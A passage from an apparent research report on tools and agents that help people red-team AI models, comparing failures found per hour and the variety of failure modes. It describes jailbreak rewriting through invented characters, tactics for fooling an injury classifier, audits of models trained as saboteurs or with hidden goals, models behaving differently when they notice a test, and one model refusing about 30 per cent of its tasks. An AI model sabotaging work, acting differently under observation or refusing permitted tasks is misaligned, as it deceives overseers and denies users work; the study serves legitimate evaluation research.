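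4. The tool runs the target model on all of them and sorts them by failure score.
5. The person reads the top few, accepts the valid ones, ignores the rest and moves related tests into subtopics.
6. The accepted tests become available for the next prompt, and the person picks a topic for the next round.

Ribeiro and Lundberg describe a session testing Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier. The starting topic, "Sensitive", contained statements of identity such as "I am an Asian man", which the classifier handled correctly. GPT-3's first suggestions included "I am a racial minority", which the classifier wrongly called negative. They also included "I am tired of being silenced", which the classifier correctly called negative, so the person ignored it. The person sorted the valid suggestions into two subtopics, race and immigration, and opened the immigration subtopic, where the failures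 so far were borderline. The next suggestions included stronger failures, such as "I am an undocumented new hire".

Repeated rounds move gradually towards a failure, much as Redwood's word menu does, but with whole sentences instead of single words. In a later study, one participant accepted a series of negative reviews that the classifier scored as steadily more positive. Its confidence in "positive" was 0 for "This is not good", 0.28 for a complaint about pizza, 0.6 for one about escargot and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". The participant only had to keep the sentences that were still complaints, without having to think of any that would fool the classifier.

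The accepted tests also remain useful when the target model changes. When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran the same collection on Google's sentiment classifier, most topics revealed failures at once. The immigration topic did not, but a single round of new suggestions found some. (AdaTest has a second loop, in which developers retrain the target model on the failures and test it again.)

### What the fivefold and tenfold gains measure

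Ribeiro and Lundberg ran two timed studies. In the first, ten people with a background in machine learning tested the sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an older language model used here to complete sentences. Each person did eight tasks of eight minutes, half with AdaTest and half with CheckList, an earlier method in which people write templates that a program fills in to produce many tests. Every task started from four tests that the target model passed. People found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Someone found fewer failures with AdaTest only once, by a single test.

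The comparison is therefore with another tool, CheckList. Its users had templates, and Ribeiro and Lundberg built them a matching web page with live scores so that differences in the interface would not determine the result. They also removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting. Otherwise, a generator could have inflated its count by producing many versions of the same test.

In the second study, 24 people with no technical background tested Perspective, a commercial service that scores comments for toxicity. Half described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. They looked for political statements they would feel comfortable posting but that the service rated as toxic. For each of two topics, left-wing and right-wing opinion, they spent five minutes typing statements into a page that updated the score at every keystroke, then ten minutes using AdaTest. They found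 about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Microsoft's summary gives the figure as "up to" ten times.

This is closer to a comparison with unaided work, meaning a person with a live score and no other help. But everyone used the plain page first, so some of the gain could be practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated that practice could account for a factor of at most 2.5, because people improved by that much on the plain page between the first topic and the second. Those people had also spent ten minutes with AdaTest by then, so the estimate probably overstates the effect of practice. Dividing the gain by 2.5 still leaves a factor of four.

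The tenfold figure counts failed tests, which are not necessarily breaks. Six more people read statements meant to represent their own political side and judged whether they could imagine posting them. They approved statements twice as often when the writer shared their politics as when the writer was role-playing. If they also rejected a larger share of AdaTest's statements than of typed ones, the gain in breaks would be less than tenfold. GPT-3 could supply any number of political opinions, but the gap in approval suggests that a person still had to know which ones a real conservative or progressive would post, and that people role-playing the other side were poor at this.

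A smaller trial had a similar result. A bilingual speaker with no technical background spent 20 minutes on each of two commercial systems, dividing the time between AdaTest and a plain page. With AdaTest, they found 32 gender errors in English-to-Portuguese translations, compared with 4 without it. In a system that picks out people's names, they found 16 errors with AdaTest and none without it. The differences are large but come from one person.

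All these target models failed very often. A later paper's figures for earlier studies work out to 36 to 120 failures an hour with AdaTest and 12 to 30 with CheckList. Redwood's contractors, even with their tools, found between two and five failures an hour. Nobody knows whether a loop would give a fivefold gain against a target model that fails so rarely. The loop's sorted list could be more valuable there, because failures are harder to find by chance, or it could contain almost nothing but invalid tests.

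### Giving some of the control back

In that later paper, *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) argue that AdaTest hands too much of the work to the model. It produces tests similar to the existing ones, but the person can't see what the model treats as similar and has no direct way to ask for something else, so after the first few tests the system largely determines where the search goes.

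Their revised tool, AdaTest++, adds four things:

- a box for plain requests, such as "Write sentences about friendship"
- ready-made requests with blanks to fill in, based on the habits of six researchers who study algorithmic harm
- a diagram of all the topics so far, with the number of passed and failed tests in each
- a third label, "Not sure", for cases the person wants to come back to

The ready-made requests help experts test theories about what makes a model fail, as well as collect failures. One of the six researchers noticed that a sentiment classifier had labeled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it would mislabel any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. One of the ready-made requests lets a user type in such a pattern and have GPT-3 write examples of it.

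Six practitioners at a large technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three tested a commercial sentiment classifier and three a question-answering bot. They saved 1.67 tests a minute, half of which (0.83 a minute) were failures. Rastogi and colleagues call this comparable to the earlier results for AdaTest, although the AdaTest++ participants had broader tasks and more choice of topic. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the extra controls helped.

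GPT-3 generated four-fifths of the failures that people found in the sentiment classifier and nearly two-thirds of those in the bot. Writing by hand was still important at the start, when the people testing the bot worked from their own ideas. One, for example, saw a children's maths textbook nearby and typed simple sums. As the session went on, they took more of their ideas from GPT-3's surprising suggestions.

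The weak point was judging which answers were failures. The answers participants marked as failures included claims that the best band is probably Radiohead and that eggs are the best breakfast. Rastogi and colleagues interpret such answers as a possible preference for Western culture, but a validator might well call them harmless opinions. People testing the bot also marked an average of 6.3 tests per person as "Not sure", compared with 1.6 for the classifier. When a task is loosely defined, a loop can produce cases faster than its user can work out what the right answer would be.

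### The same loop with images

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to systems that recognise or describe pictures. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and the paper's tool, AdaVision, searches a public collection of five billion captioned images for the closest matches. It uses CLIP, a model that converts text and images into comparable lists of numbers. The target model labels each image, and the user marks a few of the results as passes, failures or off topic.

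The tool starts its next search from a point between the description and up to three of the images the user has marked, giving priority to failures. If the target model missed a stop sign covered in snow, the tool looks for more snow-covered stop signs. Two small classifiers, which train in less than a second, learn from the user's marks and move likely failures to the top of the results. GPT-3 suggests new topics.

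Forty people with graduate training in machine learning tested commercial or leading research models. They spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and the same time with a reduced version. The reduced version had the same image search and showed the target model's output, but it did not adapt to failures, sort the results or suggest topics. People worked on a different category in each round, in random order. They had to change topic after 8 or 10 failures so that nobody could inflate their score by exploiting one weakness.

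They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twenty-eight of the 40 found at least one topic with enough failures to reach the limit, and 12 found two or more. With the reduced version, those numbers were 16 and 1. They also rated the work as easier with the full tool, giving it 3.1 on a five-point difficulty scale, compared with 4.1 for the reduced version.

The twofold gain is the smallest of the three but the most informative. The same people produced both sets of results with the same search engine and image collection, so the difference must come from the features that Gao and colleagues switched off. Much of AdaTest's fivefold and tenfold gains may come simply from a fast supply of candidates, which the reduced version of AdaVision already provided.

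Gao and colleagues also compared people using AdaVision with DOMINO, a fully automated program that groups a model's known errors and writes a caption for each group. DOMINO proposed 30 topics for each target model. With one captioning method, 62 per cent of the captions were nonsensical or left out the object under test, and with another, 33 per cent were. One was "a photo of skiing at sandal". A strong classifier failed on 7 to 9 per cent of new images matching the sensible captions, compared with 28 per cent of images for topics from AdaVision.

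The comparison favoured AdaVision in one respect, because the new images came from the collection its users had been searching. DOMINO had only a standard test set to work from, on which the classifier made few mistakes. But the nonsensical captions were a failure of judgement, and a person reading the list would have thrown them out in minutes.

### Two early attempts to hand over more

In 2022, Redwood tried to automate more of the work. As a modest first step, the team asked GPT-3 to paraphrase 1,492 training passages that the contractors had written by hand, changing names and details but keeping the key events and any hint of injury. GPT-3 kept paraphrasing each passage until the classifier had accepted between 5 and 10 versions as safe. The team discarded the versions that the classifier flagged, since only those it accepted could be failures.

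This gave 12,514 new passages, and people labelled all of them. They found an injury in 21 per cent of the paraphrases, compared with 46 per cent of the handwritten passages. The team started with about 690 injurious passages and gained about 2,600 more, almost four times as many, but there were more than eight times as many passages to read. The filter probably caused part of the drop in the injury rate. When a paraphrase lost the injury, the classifier was right to accept it, so those paraphrases were especially likely to pass the filter.

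In the second attempt, Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model as an attacker, but it produced little variety and many examples that were wrongly counted as failures. The team dropped the idea early and collected no rigorous figures, so their report shows that they were discouraged more than that the approach failed.

Stronger models have removed some of these obstacles. A model no longer needs special training to act as the attacker, because current models can follow a written description of what to look for. It is also easier to get varied attacks, since a team can start each run from a different instruction. In the AuditBench experiments described earlier, the tool that helped the AI agent most was a second model that wrote many varied prompts.

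The problem of mistaken failures is only partly solved. A capable model can now usually tell whether anyone gets hurt in a passage. It can also judge the output of a much smaller target model, such as Redwood's classifier, without the circularity that troubled Ziegler and colleagues. The circularity returns when the target is one of the strongest models available, because the judge may miss the same things the target does.

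### Why checking becomes the limit

Suppose people spend w minutes writing each candidate and c minutes checking it, and a share p of the candidates turn out to be breaks. Then:

human minutes per break = (w + c) / p

Tools mainly reduce w and often reduce p as well. They have little effect on c, because reading a candidate takes just as long whether a person or a model wrote it. The figures in this example are invented.

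| Arrangement | Writing (w) | Checking (c) | Share that are breaks (p) | Human minutes per break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 18 | 3 | 70% | 30 |
| Test-proposal loop | 2 | 3 | 50% | 10 |
| Model writes everything | 0 | 3 | 20% | 15 |
| Model writes, second model screens | 0 | 3 | 60% | 5 |

The loop cuts the human time to a third. Automating the last two minutes of writing then increases it, because validators have to read more failed candidates for each break. Once the model does all the writing (w = 0), generating candidates faster doesn't help. Two validators working eight hours each can check 320 candidates a day, whether the model has written 500 or 50,000. They can find more breaks only if each check is quicker or the candidates are better.

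A second model can do the sorting, but its mistakes are hard to see. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates are breaks, and the second model passes on 250 candidates, of which 150 are breaks. The validators see a good yield, 60 per cent, but the other 50 breaks are among the 750 discarded candidates, which nobody reads. The team can't know what the model is missing unless it checks some of the discards. Checking a random 100 would take five hours and find about seven breaks.

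Redwood's paraphrases show that a method with a low yield can still save money. At the team's estimate of 33 cents a label, Redwood paid about $1.57 in labelling for each injurious paraphrase, more than double the 72 cents for each injurious handwritten passage. But nobody had to write the paraphrases, whereas contractors' time cost about $8 for each break in the baseline classifier, even with the word menu. These figures don't show whether a reworded failure is worth as much as a new one. Labels were cheap because the passages were four sentences long. If c is 20 minutes instead of 3, as it could easily be for a long session with an AI agent, the third arrangement in the table takes 100 minutes per break, compared with 54 for working alone.

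### Agent-run testing

Developers now use AI agents to run whole tests on this scale. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a free tool called Petri. A researcher briefly describes a situation to explore. Over a conversation of many turns, an "auditor" model then plays the users and simulates any software the target model tries to use. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception, and people read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Anthropic says this lets a researcher test an idea with "only minutes of hands-on effort".

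Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a standard run with 181 instructions and two auditor models, which produces 362 transcripts for each target model. Three judges score each transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores. A person who spent five minutes on each transcript would need about 30 hours per target model to read them all.

How much the agents can find on their own depends on the task. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested three of them on models in which researchers had planted faults. The first found a hidden goal 13 per cent of the time, or 42 per cent when the team ran many copies and pooled their findings. The second designed tests for a given behaviour, and in 88 per cent of its runs the tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying and uncovered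 7 of 10 planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts "which a human must review".

The best evidence for keeping a person involved comes from a blind test at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to study the results and identified all five correctly. The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

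The agent's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost these cases when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Assuming five minutes per transcript, a person can read only 24 of the 2,100 in two hours, so the researcher also depended on the agent's ranking to choose which ones to read.

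This is a strong but narrow result for the middle path. The study had one auditor, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, and the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. Nobody tried the task without the agent. The two harmless models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, and Treutlein and colleagues say that the scores alone would have been enough to identify the saboteurs if those two had behaved better. The agent's mistake looks easy to fix. A summary that listed the ten worst transcripts would have shown the sabotage without anyone searching for it, so the need for a person at that step may not last.

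### Handing over the checking

Since checking is the bottleneck, judging is the most valuable job to automate. Anthropic tested 11 models as judges while it was building Bloom, a tool that generates many scenarios to test for a single behaviour. Its staff scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with the models' scores, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for the weakest judge.

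The choice of judge therefore matters a great deal, and a team should test its own judge before trusting it. With only forty transcripts, the approximate 95 per cent interval for the best result runs from 0.74 to 0.93. The staff who set the standard also work for the company whose models came closest to it, and those models may reflect the company's view of what counts as bad behaviour. Judges released since then may well do better.

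Agreement with people is also an imperfect goal, because people miss things. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) looked at errors in the tests used to grade AI agents, a different task that needs similar judgement. In one case, the program that produced the official answer dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models that checked it flagged the problem, but the human experts had not. The study used the experts' corrections as its standard, so it counted this correct finding as a disagreement. In another case, the experts added an arguably unnecessary rule about the format of an answer.

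Models can also check far more than people would. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites work at the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model-based analysis covered 6,390 transcripts. A person spending five minutes on each would need more than 500 hours. Among other problems, the analysis found a model that had refused about 30 per cent of its tasks by submitting a refusal as its answer. Anyone looking only at the pass rate would have mistaken these refusals for a lack of ability.

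A sensible division is to have a model judge everything and have people check whatever it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. People should also settle cases where two judges disagree. This uses human time where a verdict is most likely to change, though that time is still limited.

### What people still decide

People who use these agents write instructions instead of attacks, and they spend much of their time deciding what to test. Petri's developers say that most of their effort goes into listing behaviours and situations, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They then write rough instructions, drop the ones that are redundant or unclear, try the rest on a few models and read the transcripts to see whether the auditor did what they meant.

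The work of making tests realistic is hard to see in a count of failures. Target models increasingly notice when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Petri's developers tried adding a program that checks each of the auditor's moves and asks for a rewrite if it seems implausible. They also tried revising the instructions by hand, adding names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the program alone cut the rate at which the target mentioned being tested by a median of 37 per cent, the hand revisions alone by 22 per cent, and both together by 47 per cent.

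In this comparison, the program did more than the people, though they still added something to it. The changes also had a side effect that was visible only in the transcripts. Several target models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which looked like better behaviour, but some of them probably never noticed the opportunity to misbehave because the more realistic scenarios hid it too well.

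Most of this evidence comes from organisations with an interest in the results. Anthropic compares its own models with its competitors', and its own often do well. It has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software, and says it did so to keep the tool independent of any AI developer. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) make the boldest claim about time in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, where they say their agent reduces weeks of work to hours while the operator concentrates on what to test. All three work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the agent.

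None of these studies compared people working alone, people using a test-proposal loop and people using an agent over equal paid hours. A team can run a small version of this comparison by recording how long its people spend writing tests, briefing the agent and checking results under each setup, then dividing each total by the number of confirmed failures.

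## Checking whether assistance narrows the failures found

Measuring hours per confirmed failure gives a repeat of a known trick the same weight as the first example of a new one. Developers who want to understand how a target model fails also need to know how many failure modes their team has found. A failure mode is a group of failures that share one underlying cause or tactic. If everyone who uses a tool finds the same few weaknesses, the tool could reduce the hours spent per failure and still leave the developer knowing less about how the model fails.

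### How a tool can narrow or widen the search

The simplest cause of narrowing is that everyone sees the same suggestions. Redwood's word menu used one masked language model and one classifier for all contractors, so two people who clicked the same word in the same passage would see the same replacements in the same order. A drafting assistant that chooses words partly at random avoids exact repeats, but its drafts may still be built on the same idea.

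People can also anchor on a draft, changing its details but keeping its approach. Once an attack works, they have good reason to repeat it, especially if they earn a bonus for each success. In a test-proposal loop such as AdaTest, the software also encourages repetition, because it favours the most successful tests as the basis for new ones.

But a tool can also give people ideas they would not have had, or prompt them to leave a topic they have already explored thoroughly. The AdaVision trial similarly required people to change topic after 8 or 10 failures. Even a tool that only saves typing leaves people more time to explore.

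A tool can help each person find more failure modes while reducing the number the team finds overall. Suppose ten people working unaided find three failure modes each, with little overlap, for a total of 22 distinct ones. With the tool, they find five each, but mostly the same ones, for a total of only 12. A trial therefore needs to count distinct failure modes across the whole group.

### Measures of variety

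The most direct check is to count distinct failure modes. Someone who does not know which failures were found with the tool sorts them all into groups by cause, and a second person sorts a sample to check. It is hard to decide how broad each group should be. Surge AI describes two tactics that its labellers used against Redwood's classifier. They wrote that something had to happen to prevent an injury, and then that it did not happen. They also used poetic description, as in "he looked down at the wine-colored wetness exiting his body". One sorter might put both tactics under "implied injuries", while another might split the poetic passages by type of metaphor. Such differences matter little if the same people sort the failures found with and without the tool, but they make counts from different projects hard to compare.

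The number of failure modes also grows with the number of breaks, so a set of 200 breaks will usually contain more failure modes than a set of 40. To compare the two sets at equal size, researchers can draw 40 of the 200 breaks at random, count the failure modes among them, and average the count over many draws.

Topic coverage takes less work to measure. The team lists the topics it cares about and reports the share in which it found at least one failure. This shows which listed topics have no failures found yet, but it misses any failure outside the list, and a topic with one trivial failure counts as covered.

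Software can also compare the texts directly. Deng and colleagues used a score based on how many words the prompts had in common, with a higher score for fewer shared words. Other researchers convert each text into an embedding, as a language model does with words, and measure the angle between the two lists of numbers a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) used this method on metaphors, comparing each with the average of all the others from the same condition. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, note that the numbers in an embedding have no clear meaning and that researchers can choose from a huge number of embedding models.

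A more basic problem with human adversaries is that the similarity between two texts doesn't show whether they fail for the same reason. In Surge AI's example of the first tactic, Jackie has to press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. A passage about climbers who will freeze unless they reach a hut by dark, and don't reach it, uses the same trick with almost none of the same words. An assistant that changed only names and settings would therefore score well for variety without finding anything new.

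The rate at which new failure modes appear shows whether a search is running dry. A standard statistical estimate, called Good–Turing, uses the failure modes that have turned up only once:

chance that the next break shows a new failure mode ≈ failure modes seen exactly once / breaks so far

If 50 breaks fall into 12 failure modes, and five of those modes have appeared only once, the chance that the next break will reveal a new mode is about 10 per cent. This estimate assumes that the search continues in the same way, so it covers only what the team's current people and tools are likely to find. A different method might still find many new modes.

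### The break-even rule

Speed and variety combine in a simple formula:

new failure modes per hour = breaks per hour × share of breaks that show a new failure mode

The table uses invented numbers for a team that works for 40 hours in each condition.

| Invented figures | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks per hour | 3 | 5 |
| Share showing a new failure mode | 40% | 20% |
| New failure modes per hour | 1.2 | 1.0 |
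| Breaks in 40 hours | 120 | 200 |
| Failure modes in 40 hours | 48 | 40 |

The assisted team finds 80 more breaks but eight fewer failure modes. To match the unaided team, at least 24 per cent of its breaks would have to reveal a new failure mode. If a tool multiplies breaks per hour by g, the share that reveal new failure modes can fall to 1/g of the unaided share before the benefit disappears. Redwood's tools made contractors about 1.7 times as fast against the retrained classifier, so the share could fall to 59 per cent of its unaided level. The best question-answering assistant multiplied breaks per hour by 7.3, so the share could fall to 14 per cent of that level.

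The rule gives repeats no value, which is too harsh, because they show how reliably a trick works and may be useful as training examples. If a repeat is worth a fraction v of a new failure mode, the unaided team in the example produces 1.2 + 1.8v of value per hour and the assisted team produces 1.0 + 4v. These are equal when v is about 0.09, so a team that values repeats more highly than that should choose the tool. It is best to set v before the trial, because it can easily decide the result.

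The share of new failure modes also falls as the work goes on and the easy ones run out. In a short session, nearly everything a person finds may be new. Most of the timed comparisons described so far gave people 8 to 20 minutes at a stretch, which leaves little time for narrowing to show.

### Why a fooling rate does not measure variety

Bartolo and colleagues call the validated model error rate "an indicator of the diversity of the collected training data". Earlier projects they cite give this some support, since asking people to beat a model produced more varied examples. But the rate only measures how often examples beat the target model. The roughly 189 examples that did so in their best setting could all exploit the same weakness, or each a different one. Choosing drafts that the target model appears to get wrong could also narrow the failures found. If the generator often writes one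 kind of question that the target gets wrong, workers will see that kind first.

In automated experiments by Deng and colleagues, the success and variety of attacks did not rise and fall together. The researchers had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, rewrite harmful requests in the voices of different characters and send them to six target models. Some runs used one fixed character, and others invented new characters to suit each request.

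| Characters used | Attacks that succeeded | Word-variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| One yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Newly invented experts in attacking models | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Newly invented ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The historical revisionist had the highest success rate and the lowest variety in the table. The yoga instructor succeeded less often than the version with no character, but its wording was more varied. GPT-4o also judged which attacks had succeeded, so the successes are unconfirmed, but success rate would still have been a poor guide to the variety of the prompts.

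The word score can also miss repetition, because prompts can use the same trick in different words. Deng and colleagues listed the terms that most distinguished successful prompts from failed ones. Without characters, the list included "historical figures", "prohibition" and "era", which suggests that many successes came from setting the request in the past. For the invented ordinary users, who had the best variety score, it included "story", "craft" and "compelling narrative". Their successful prompts may have relied on a different trick, asking for a story, with more varied words around it.

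### Repeated tactics at Redwood

Members of the Redwood team later wrote that many contractors had found simple tactics and used them repeatedly. Surge AI describes this as a deliberate method in which labellers who found an attack strategy that worked could "double down" on it and explore related ones. The contractors also tended to stay near the borderline of what counted as an injury.

Redwood's own researchers got different results from the same tool. Besides the earlier passage about exploding eyes, Ziegler and colleagues give one in which a man's heart explodes and he dies at once. A researcher found it after about an hour of attempts. They attribute the contrast partly to researchers' different rules of thumb, and say that the failures found depend greatly on who is looking.

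This suggests that the contractors' habits and instructions limited them more than the menu did. They were told to push the score down, which favoured faint injuries, while the researchers were free to look for something blatant. But the menu may still have narrowed the attacks. A few striking passages from people who knew the classifier well can't rule that out, and Redwood did not compare the variety of attacks written with and without the menu. The team published both the hand-written and the tool-assisted passages, so somebody could sort a sample of each by type of attack. The comparison would be rough, because contractors wrote the two sets against different versions of the classifier.

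Partway through the hand-written round, Redwood replaced the target model with one trained on some of the attacks collected so far, to get more varied examples. It made a similar change once during the tool-assisted round. Members of the team later said they should have done this far more often, in many small batches, so that the model would learn to resist the current tactics and contractors would have to find others.

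One of the paper's results supports this advice. Passages that beat the final classifier beat the earlier versions nearly as often, so the weaknesses they exploited had existed from the start. Passages that beat the earlier versions worked less well on the final one. The contractors had apparently used easier tricks against the earlier versions, and moved on to the harder weaknesses only when retraining made those tricks fail.

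### The failures AdaTest left behind

Better evidence that a tool can leave failures undiscovered comes from searching the same area again with a second tool. In *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, Khani and Ribeiro (2023) started from a model that judges whether two questions ask the same thing. Ribeiro and Lundberg had already used AdaTest to test and retrain it on six concepts, working on each "until finding failures becomes qualitatively difficult". One concept was that a word means the same as the negation of its opposite, so that becoming "a positive person" matches becoming "a person who is not negative".

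Khani and Ribeiro's tool, CoDev, decides where to look in a different way:

1. The user supplies a few labelled examples of a concept.
2. The tool trains a small "local" model on that concept alone.
3. GPT-3 writes new examples, and the tool favours those on which the local model and the target model disagree.
4. The user labels these examples, and the tool retrains both models on the answers.
5. The cycle repeats until the two models stop disagreeing.

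When the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so each label should give the tool new information. Starting from AdaTest's data, CoDev quickly found about five more groups of bugs per concept, with many failures in each group.

AdaTest's users stopped when failures became hard to find with the tool, but this proved an unreliable sign that few were left. A team relying on the Good–Turing estimate could make the same mistake, because the estimate can fall towards zero while there are still whole groups of failures that the tool can't reach.

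The study did not test unaided people, so its result does not show that AdaTest found less variety than they would have. A second search by new people might have found more failures with any tool, or with none. Khani and Ribeiro also decided themselves what counted as a separate group. CoDev succeeded with the same generator, GPT-3, which suggests that the problem was more in how AdaTest directed the generator than in what the generator could write.

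Khani and Ribeiro also tested whether CoDev could search beyond a narrow set of starting examples. They gave it ten product reviews in which every mention of "battery life" was positive and every mention of "my skin" was negative, and a stronger model stood in for the user. GPT-3 soon began writing reviews that broke this pattern, because the two models disagreed there. After five rounds, the retrained model was right on 94.5 per cent of a balanced set of reviews, up from 82.6 per cent. Adding the same number of reviews from the biased set instead lowered the figure to 80.7 per cent. The biased set contained no exceptions to the pattern, so it was an easy baseline to beat, but the result does show that a tool can widen a search that starts narrow.

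### How a list of topics widened the search

The clearest evidence that assistance can widen the range of failures found comes from a user study of CheckList, the template-based method that AdaTest's users later outperformed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked 18 people with experience of language technology to test a BERT model on the same question-matching task. They divided the participants into three equal groups, gave each person two hours, including time to read the instructions, and told everyone to write tests exploring different abilities of the model.

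One group had no further help. Another had short descriptions of abilities to test, such as handling negation, typos and the order of events. The third had those descriptions and software that filled in templates and suggested words. The table shows averages per person.

| | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
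| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating or worse | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the list of abilities tested more than twice as many abilities as the unaided group and found two and a half times as many bugs. The unaided group stayed within four abilities, while the other two groups covered the whole list between them. The list, a page of text, accounted for nearly all of the wider coverage. The templates greatly increased the number of examples in each test, but added only 0.3 abilities and 0.7 bugs.

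A bug is a test that the model failed, and each test examined one behaviour, so the bug count is closer to a count of failure modes than of breaks. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but someone who had written no tests rated them again and got almost identical totals. The count of abilities is more doubtful, because the researchers sorted the tests using the same list that two of the groups could see. An unaided person who explored something outside the list might have received no credit for it. The paper also does not report whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random, and each group had only six people.

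A list could make people ignore anything it leaves out. In another part of the study, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier. The team thought of about 30 tests, and some covered things the list left out, including texts of different lengths and complaints that depend on an unstated expectation, such as that a room had no air conditioning. The team members were specialists who knew their product, so people new to a task might follow a list more closely.

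Generated suggestions may also widen a search, though the evidence is weaker. Several users of Deng and colleagues' character-based system said that its suggestions got them out of repetitive patterns, and all 11 were surprised by prompts that it wrote from their own characters. One participant reversed a suggestion about a character's technical skill, writing instead as a researcher who lacked technical support and had urgent work to finish, and got past the target model's safeguards. But these are mostly participants' own accounts, everyone used the system last, and Deng and colleagues did not count the different tactics used with and without it. The creativity ratings for CulturalTeaming's hints are weak evidence for the same reason.

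None of the studies cited here randomly assigned people to work with or without a tool and then counted the distinct failure modes each group found. Bartolo and colleagues assigned workers at random but did not sort the breaks by cause. A researcher could still do this with their data, by sorting the 37 or so breaks from the unassisted group and comparing them with repeated random draws of 37 from the best assisted setting. The AdaVision trial counted the topics in which each person found many failures, and people with the full tool had more such topics. But the comparison group also had a search tool, and a count for each person does not show whether different people kept finding the same topics.

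### Indirect evidence from writing and ideas

Researchers have studied narrowing much more thoroughly in ordinary writing than in the search for model failures. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one trained on human feedback. Essays written with the feedback-trained model were more alike in both wording and content. In another experiment, each ChatGPT user had more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because the model had proposed similar ideas to different people. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites Doshi and Hauser's similar finding that AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made them resemble each other. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes the support for such narrowing from controlled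 studies as partial.

Jo and Raghavan let people use a chatbot however they liked. In two randomised trials, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera, half of them with the chatbot. Of those with the chatbot, 91 per cent of the story writers and 83 per cent of the pitch writers asked it for at least one complete draft. The chatbot's drafts were very similar, and its stories often began "I woke up". People then edited the drafts heavily, which recovered much of the lost variety, but by most measures their final texts were still more alike than those of people who wrote alone. People with more experience of AI relied more on the chatbot's suggestions and produced more similar work.

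The stage at which the model helps seems to matter. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* found that AI-generated ideas made a group's metaphors more alike. Groups that included people writing in a second language produced more varied metaphors, but with AI assistance they kept this advantage only when people generated the ideas themselves.

This evidence about finding failures is indirect. Story writers have no target model to beat, and no model is retrained to resist their favourite themes and so force them to try others. Two attacks can also share a style but exploit different weaknesses. The most applicable finding is that one model gives similar ideas to different people, since ideas for attacks could converge in the same way. If they do, drafting assistants and test-proposal loops are more likely to narrow the range of failures found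 than highlighting, which leaves the person to think of the change.

### How instructions direct the search

A team's instructions can narrow its search before anyone uses a tool. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from an open request to make a model behave badly to a detailed list of harms in a single area. They then rewrote the instructions from five exercises that human testers had carried out, adapting each set for each of three areas of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker followed each of the 45 versions to produce 100 attacks, which it sent to five target models.

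The success rate depended on the instructions in ways that would be hard to guess. Attacks succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time when the instructions named only a broad area of harm, 16.1 per cent when they named a subdivision of it, and 17.3 per cent when they named a specific harm. Changing the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that the organisers design what a test covers, and that the test cannot show the absence of harms its instructions left out.

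In a study by Feffer and colleagues, attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4 per cent when they did not. They suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate. If so, examples could also make the attacks less varied, but the study counted successful attacks and not distinct failure modes. It used only five original sets of instructions, so some other feature of the sets with examples could explain the difference. It also had no human participants. An organiser working with people could give different testers different examples, which might preserve variety.

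### Steps to keep the search wide

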